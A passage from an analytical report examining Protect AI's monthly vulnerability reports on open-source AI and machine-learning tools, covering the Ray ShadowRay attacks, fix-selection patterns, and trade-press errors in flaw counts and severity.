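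Protect AI did not explain how it chose which flaws to highlight. It may have preferred well-known products or a mix of attack types, which would be reasonable for a newsletter. But readers who patched only the "top" flaws in June would have fixed a log-forging bug and missed 11 critical entries.

The impact lines usually described the worst case, with the conditions given in the text below. The impact line for an MLflow flaw in January included "potential for system takeover". According to the explanation, takeover required login keys on the server and an MLflow process with permission to read them.

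### How deployment changes the risk

Each score in the tables measures the severity of a flaw and is the same for every installation. The actual risk to an installation also depends on who can reach the server and what they can already do there.

SecurityWeek noted that H2O-3, MLflow and Ray did not require a login by default. H2O-3, which had three of November's four unfixed critical flaws, was also open to the network by default, so the takeover warning was accurate for a default installation.

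The risk from other flaws depended more on how the software was set up. The PyTorch Serve flaw affected only exposed servers, and January's MLflow flaws did not affect Databricks' hosted version. Protect AI noted that a file-overwriting flaw in Triton could allow remote code execution in "nonstandard deployments".

Many of the later entries required the attacker to already have an account. In June, three flaws rated 8.1 let users of AnythingLLM or Lunary gain higher privileges or create new administrators. These flaws would hardly matter on a server with one trusted user, but they could be serious on a server shared by a company's staff or customers.

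In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, rejected the word "vulnerability" and called the findings bugs, because Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send it. Anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard to exploit the command injection flaw could already use the dashboard to run the same code, so the flaw gave an attacker nothing new. Protection had to come from outside Ray, through a network that kept strangers from reaching it.

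Anyscale had fixed four of the five bugs by 30 November 2023. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of a login. Anyscale had not added one because it feared that users would trust a login too much and not secure the network, but it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add one later.

The argument about the command injection flaw is sound, but it relies on users to isolate their servers, which the usual setup did not always help them do. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes ready-made deployment code that made the dashboard listen on every network interface, which could expose it to the internet by default.

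### Evidence of attacks

The security company Oligo found attackers using exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and access tokens. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates it from September 2023 to March 2024.

Protect AI's *ShadowRay* traced the exploited vulnerabilities to research by Sierra Haex on huntr, in collaboration with the company's own staff. But the attackers used CVE-2023-48022, Ray's lack of a login, which was not among the three Ray flaws in the November issue (CVE-2023-6019, CVE-2023-6020 and CVE-2023-6021). OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* also shows that MITRE, not huntr, assigned the identifier.

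Protect AI's account may still be partly right. The company wrote that Haex's key finding was remote code execution without a login, and that it had respected the maintainers' wishes by not issuing CVEs for every Ray problem. The researchers may well have found the weakness used in ShadowRay, though Protect AI did not list it in the monthly report. The advice for the three listed Ray flaws was to upgrade, but a user who upgraded and left the dashboard open to the internet would still have been vulnerable to ShadowRay.

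CVE-2023-48022 and the listed command injection flaw have the same CVSS vector and score, 9.8, but Anyscale had fixed the command injection flaw and disputed CVE-2023-48022. According to Oligo, many security scanners ignore disputed CVEs, so users may never have received a warning. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) reported that Anyscale responded to the attacks with a tool for checking whether a server was exposed. Ray has also offered an optional login since version 2.52.0. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* describes a second wave of attacks through the same flaw in November 2025, when more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed.

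Attackers targeted at least two flaws that the reports listed, the MLflow file-reading flaws CVE-2023-1177 and CVE-2024-3848. The second scored only 7.5 in the May issue. The Ray command injection flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-6019* (2023), though a flaw can be exploited without appearing there.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. GCVE's 2026 figures are about 75% for the Ray flaw and 74% for CVE-2023-6831, the MLflow flaw whose score fell from 10 to 8.1. The figure is about 1% for CVE-2023-6753, the other MLflow flaw, which is still at 9.6 in huntr's record. EPSS and huntr's current CVSS scores therefore rank the two MLflow flaws in opposite order.

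### Fixed and unfixed flaws

Maintainers appear to fix flaws much more often in the tables than in the wider huntr data. Six of November's 15 flaws had no fix, but Protect AI marked all 123 entries from May to September 2024 as fixed. Ayala and Garcia found that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating on huntr remained unfixed after disclosure, while maintainers had fixed 99.7% of the flaws in other software.

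If the AI figure is even roughly right, a random selection of huntr's findings could not have produced 123 fixed entries in a row. Protect AI therefore probably selected flaws that already had a fix, or held the others back until they did. This is an inference, since the company never described such a rule, but its wording is consistent with one. In November, it wrote that the table showed each flaw's status at the time of publication, and in later issues it wrote of working with maintainers to release a fix before publication.

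The two sources may also have counted fixes differently. Ayala and Garcia took their data from huntr's pages, which could be out of date if a maintainer fixed a flaw without recording it there. They suggest that AI flaws are harder to patch, but huntr's rules may matter too, because huntr could publish a report after 90 days even if no fix existed. Reviews took 85.7 days on average, close to that limit. The study, an early summary of the research, doesn't separate these explanations.

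Selecting only fixed flaws would have avoided drawing attention to problems that users could not patch. It would also have left out the flaws for which users most needed other advice, such as restricting access to the server. Users could not rely on the NVD instead. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVEs assigned to AI flaws in their data were missing from it, partly because of a processing backlog that began in 2024.

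## How the trade press used the reports

Specialist technology and security sites covered at least eight of the twelve known reports. SecurityWeek wrote about four, more than any other outlet. SiliconANGLE wrote about three, starting with January's, and its July article was *Protect AI warns of increasing security risks in open-source AI and ML* (2024). Security Boulevard covered April's in Nathan Eddy's *Vulnerabilities for AI and ML Applications are Skyrocketing* (2024), and Techstrong.ai covered June's in *Protect AI Discloses 32 Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA and Intel AI Platforms*. SC Media covered October's on its website, SC World, and Slashdot's *AI Bug Bounty Program Finds 34 Flaws in Open-Source Tools* quotes that article at length.

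| Issue | Articles | Material beyond the report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | SecurityWeek, Dark Reading | Dark Reading interviewed Protect AI and two outside experts |
| December 2023 | None known | |
| January 2024 | SecurityWeek, SiliconANGLE | SecurityWeek added some fix details |
| February 2024 | SecurityWeek | Interview with a Protect AI co-founder |
| March 2024 | None known | |
| April 2024 | Eddy | Interview with Marcello Salvati of Protect AI |
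| May 2024 | None known | |
| June 2024 | SecurityWeek, Techstrong.ai | Techstrong.ai had comments from Dan McInerney of Protect AI |
| July 2024 | SiliconANGLE | None |
| August 2024 | SiliconANGLE | None |
| September 2024 | None known | |
| October 2024 | The Hacker News, SC Media | The Hacker News quoted individual advisories |

The number of entries in a report doesn't explain the gaps in press coverage. Protect AI's *May Vulnerability Report* had 32 entries, one more than June's, and included CVE-2024-3848, the MLflow file-reading flaw that attackers later exploited. The first flaw in the September table has a severity score of 10.

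Protect AI's publicity may explain more of the coverage. Each of the three SiliconANGLE articles is timestamped 9:00 a.m. on the day Protect AI released the issue it covered, so the company had probably sent its material to reporters in advance. If it did this for only some issues, the coverage would partly reflect Protect AI's efforts to get attention.

### What reporters added

Most articles restated Protect AI's descriptions of the flaws and its assurance that maintainers had received 45 days' notice. Several also repeated the warning about complete takeovers. SiliconANGLE's January article describes the three highlighted MLflow flaws in Protect AI's order and includes no comment from anyone outside the company.

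SecurityWeek sometimes gave more practical advice than Protect AI's reports. In its January table, Protect AI said only to update to the latest version, while SecurityWeek said that version 4.36 fixed the flaw in Transformers. SecurityWeek also noted that Protect AI had not yet published details of a critical flaw in Paddle.

The Hacker News explained some of October's attacks in more depth. In LocalAI, for example, an attacker could work out a secret access key one character at a time by measuring how long the server took to answer each guess.

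Reporters also repeated a contradiction about when researchers had found the flaws. Protect AI said its community had discovered the flaws on its January list "this month", but the next paragraph said maintainers had known about all of them for at least 45 days. SecurityWeek began its article with "Over the past month" and ended it with the 45-day figure.

Eddy went further in April, writing that researchers had uncovered 48 flaws "in April 2024 alone" and that the number of "AI-related Zero Days" had tripled since November. A zero-day is normally a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maintainers have a fix or even know about it. Maintainers had been notified of all 48 flaws well before April's issue, and many had already released fixes. The claim of tripling restated Protect AI's 220% figure, and Eddy did not mention the much lower totals in between.

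The interview in the same article was more useful. Salvati told Eddy he was most surprised by how many basic web flaws researchers had found, of kinds that most web applications no longer have because modern frameworks guard against them. He concluded that developers of AI tools were treating security as an afterthought.

Only Dark Reading is known to have asked outsiders for comment. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, said that such attacks could make AI systems reveal confidential data or give an attacker access to the systems behind them. Dustin Childs works for Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about undisclosed flaws. The initiative had not yet seen significant demand for flaws in AI tools, but Childs expected a shift toward AI soon. Both spoke about the field in general and did not assess any of the 15 flaws.

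Sean Morgan, Protect AI's chief architect, told Dark Reading that machine learning systems often have elevated privileges, so an intruder who reaches one may be able to move on to more sensitive systems. This helps explain why an ordinary web flaw could matter more in an AI tool than elsewhere.

The SecurityWeek, Dark Reading, SiliconANGLE, Security Boulevard and Hacker News articles don't quote any maintainers. This omission mattered for Ray, whose developers published their objections two weeks after the November report. A reporter who had called them might have learned earlier that they considered the open access a design choice.

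### Errors in counts and severity

| Issue | Article | Figures in the article | Protect AI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Dark Reading | "Nearly a dozen" critical, 3 high, 2 medium | 8 critical, 5 high, 2 medium |
| February 2024 | SecurityWeek | 1 critical, 7 high | 4 scores of 9.0 or more, 4 from 7.5 to 8.8 |
| June 2024 | SecurityWeek | 32 flaws | 31 flaws |
| July 2024 | SiliconANGLE | 20 critical | 4 critical out of 20 |
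| August 2024 | SiliconANGLE | Flaws in Setuptools, Lunary and Netaddr all critical | Lunary critical (9.1), Setuptools (8.8) and Netaddr (7.5) high |

For February, Protect AI's figures are the scores that SecurityWeek itself listed.

Dark Reading's November breakdown was probably correct when it appeared, because it matches what the table seems to have shown before Protect AI lowered the scores of the Ray flaws.

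The same Dark Reading article has a more serious mistake that the later revision can't explain. It says a fix existed for the H2O-3 flaw that lets an attacker run code through an uploaded model. GBHackers' *Critical AI Tool Vulnerabilities Let Attackers Execute Arbitrary Code* lists this flaw among four critical ones without a patch, and Protect AI's table lists four unfixed critical flaws with the same scores. Protect AI may have caused the confusion by writing about the flaw in the past tense ("H2O-3 allowed users to upload Java models remotely"). A user who trusted the article might have upgraded H2O-3 and left it open to the network, when the actual advice was to restrict access.

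SecurityWeek's February count of one critical and seven high-severity flaws is wrong. The same article lists critical scores for three flaws in MLflow and one in Transformers. The count of one may come from the introduction to Protect AI's report, which called only the Triton flaw critical. SecurityWeek lists that flaw at 7.5, which is only high. OODA Loop, a site that summarises security news, repeated SecurityWeek's count.

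The wrong total for June is harder to explain. BeyondMachines' *New critical vulnerabilities reported in Open Source AI/ML tools* also gives 32, but it lists the same six projects with high-severity flaws in the same order as SecurityWeek, so it probably took the number from there. OODA Loop's summary of the SecurityWeek article isn't independent either. Techstrong.ai's headline might be independent, since the site had comments from McInerney. Protect AI may therefore have given out the number 32 and corrected it later. May's total was 32, and the company reused most of its introduction each month, so it could have forgotten to change the number. No earlier version of the June page is available to check this.

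SecurityWeek made another mistake in June when it included log injection in Triton among the critical flaws. That could matter more to someone deciding what to patch than a difference of one flaw. Protect AI had highlighted the log injection flaw first, but scored it only 4.3. The critical Triton flaw was a different one, which BeyondMachines listed correctly. It let an attacker create or add to files through the log settings.

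SiliconANGLE's errors also seem to come from reading the highlights as a list of the worst flaws. In August it called all three highlighted flaws critical and omitted the other seven critical flaws in Protect AI's table, including one in LiteLLM scored 9.8. SC Media's *Critical vulnerabilities in open-source tools for AI identified* credits SiliconANGLE and also calls all three flaws critical.

For October, SC Media's figure of 34 is more credible than "a little over three dozen", the approximate total that was all The Hacker News gave. SC Media also reported that three of the flaws were critical and 18 high, and that breakdown almost certainly came from the table or from Protect AI. Slashdot and ChannelE2E both took the figure of 34 from SC Media, so the three outlets count as one source.

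Some articles had no such problems. SecurityWeek's severity ratings for January, six critical and two high, match Protect AI's table.

### "Models" in the headlines

The flaws were in software for building, running or using models, and Protect AI consistently called it "tools". Several outlets described them as flaws in models. SiliconANGLE's July article places the 20 flaws it covers "across various large language models", although the report also included flaws in general-purpose packages such as idna and zipp.

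The mistake of calling the software "models" was most common in October. The Hacker News first described flaws in open-source AI and machine learning "models", then in the next sentence said they were in "tools like ChuanhuChatGPT, Lunary, and LocalAI". CyberMaterial's *Critical AI Model Flaws Threaten Security* (2024) was probably based on that story, since it appeared a day later and names the same three tools in the same order. TechNadu's *Security Vulnerabilities in Open-Source AI and ML Models Exposed* makes the same mistake in its title.

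Dark Reading's November headline, about flaws that "Open AI Models to Takeover", is easier to defend because an attacker who controls a server can steal or replace the models on it. The article also explains that the flaws are in the infrastructure around the models.

The distinction affects what a reader should do. A reader who thinks a language model has a flaw may check which model their company uses, or wait for its developer to release a new one. To address the October flaws, they needed to find out whether anyone at the company was running Lunary or LocalAI and upgrade it. A company could have been exposed through Lunary no matter which model it used.

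### The commercial value of the findings

In the February interview with SecurityWeek, Daryan Dehghanpisheh explained why Protect AI paid bounties for bugs in other people's software. The company, which had raised $35 million in July 2023, funded the bounties from its own capital and expected to benefit in several ways. The findings drew attention to the risks of a technology that many developers and security companies did not understand well. The monthly reports and free exploit tools gave Protect AI a reputation for what Dehghanpisheh called "AI/ML threat IQ", and that reputation brought in sales leads for less than the cost of hiring a salesperson.

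Besides the eight flaws, SecurityWeek's article covers Guardian, a Protect AI product launched the month before, and the company's proposal for a new kind of software inventory. SecurityWeek wrote in its own voice that software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a program, "don't work with open source used for AI/ML development", and then quoted Dehghanpisheh in support.

The eight flaws are weak evidence for that claim. They were all in named packages, such as MLflow and Gradio, and the remedy was to upgrade. An ordinary SBOM listing those packages and their versions would have helped a company find the ones it needed to upgrade. Dehghanpisheh's argument is stronger for problems that such a list can't reveal, such as tampered training data, but none of the eight flaws was that kind of problem.

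Other coverage also promoted the company's products. SiliconANGLE ended its July article with a paragraph about Sightline, and The Hacker News spent several paragraphs on Vulnhuntr, a free Protect AI program that uses a language model to look for flaws in Python code.

Protect AI had a commercial motive to favour large totals and alarming descriptions, so readers were right to be careful with both. That motive is a weaker reason to doubt the individual flaws, because anyone could check most of them against a CVE record or a change in the project's code. The company also gave away the advice that users most needed. All eight entries in the February issue recommended upgrading, which did not require buying anything from Protect AI.

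### Notices passed on to users

Some organisations used the coverage to warn their own readers. *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities in Various Open Source AI/ML Tools*, a notice from IT at the University of California, San Francisco, summarised the possible damage from June's flaws and directed readers to Protect AI's report. The Science of Security Virtual Organization, an online community for security researchers, posted a summary of the SecurityWeek article.

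UCSF's title closely follows SecurityWeek's headline, including the words "easily exploitable". Protect AI did not use that phrase in the June issue, and SecurityWeek did not say in its article which flaws were easy to exploit or why. UCSF therefore repeated a judgment that seems to have come from a headline writer.

Some of these notices were more useful than others because they kept more detail from the original. UCSF did not name any of the affected programs, so a researcher at the university had to open Protect AI's table to find out whether the warning applied to them. BeyondMachines began its June notice by naming seven programs to check, and then gave the recommended upgrade for each critical flaw, such as version 1.9.0 for Qdrant.
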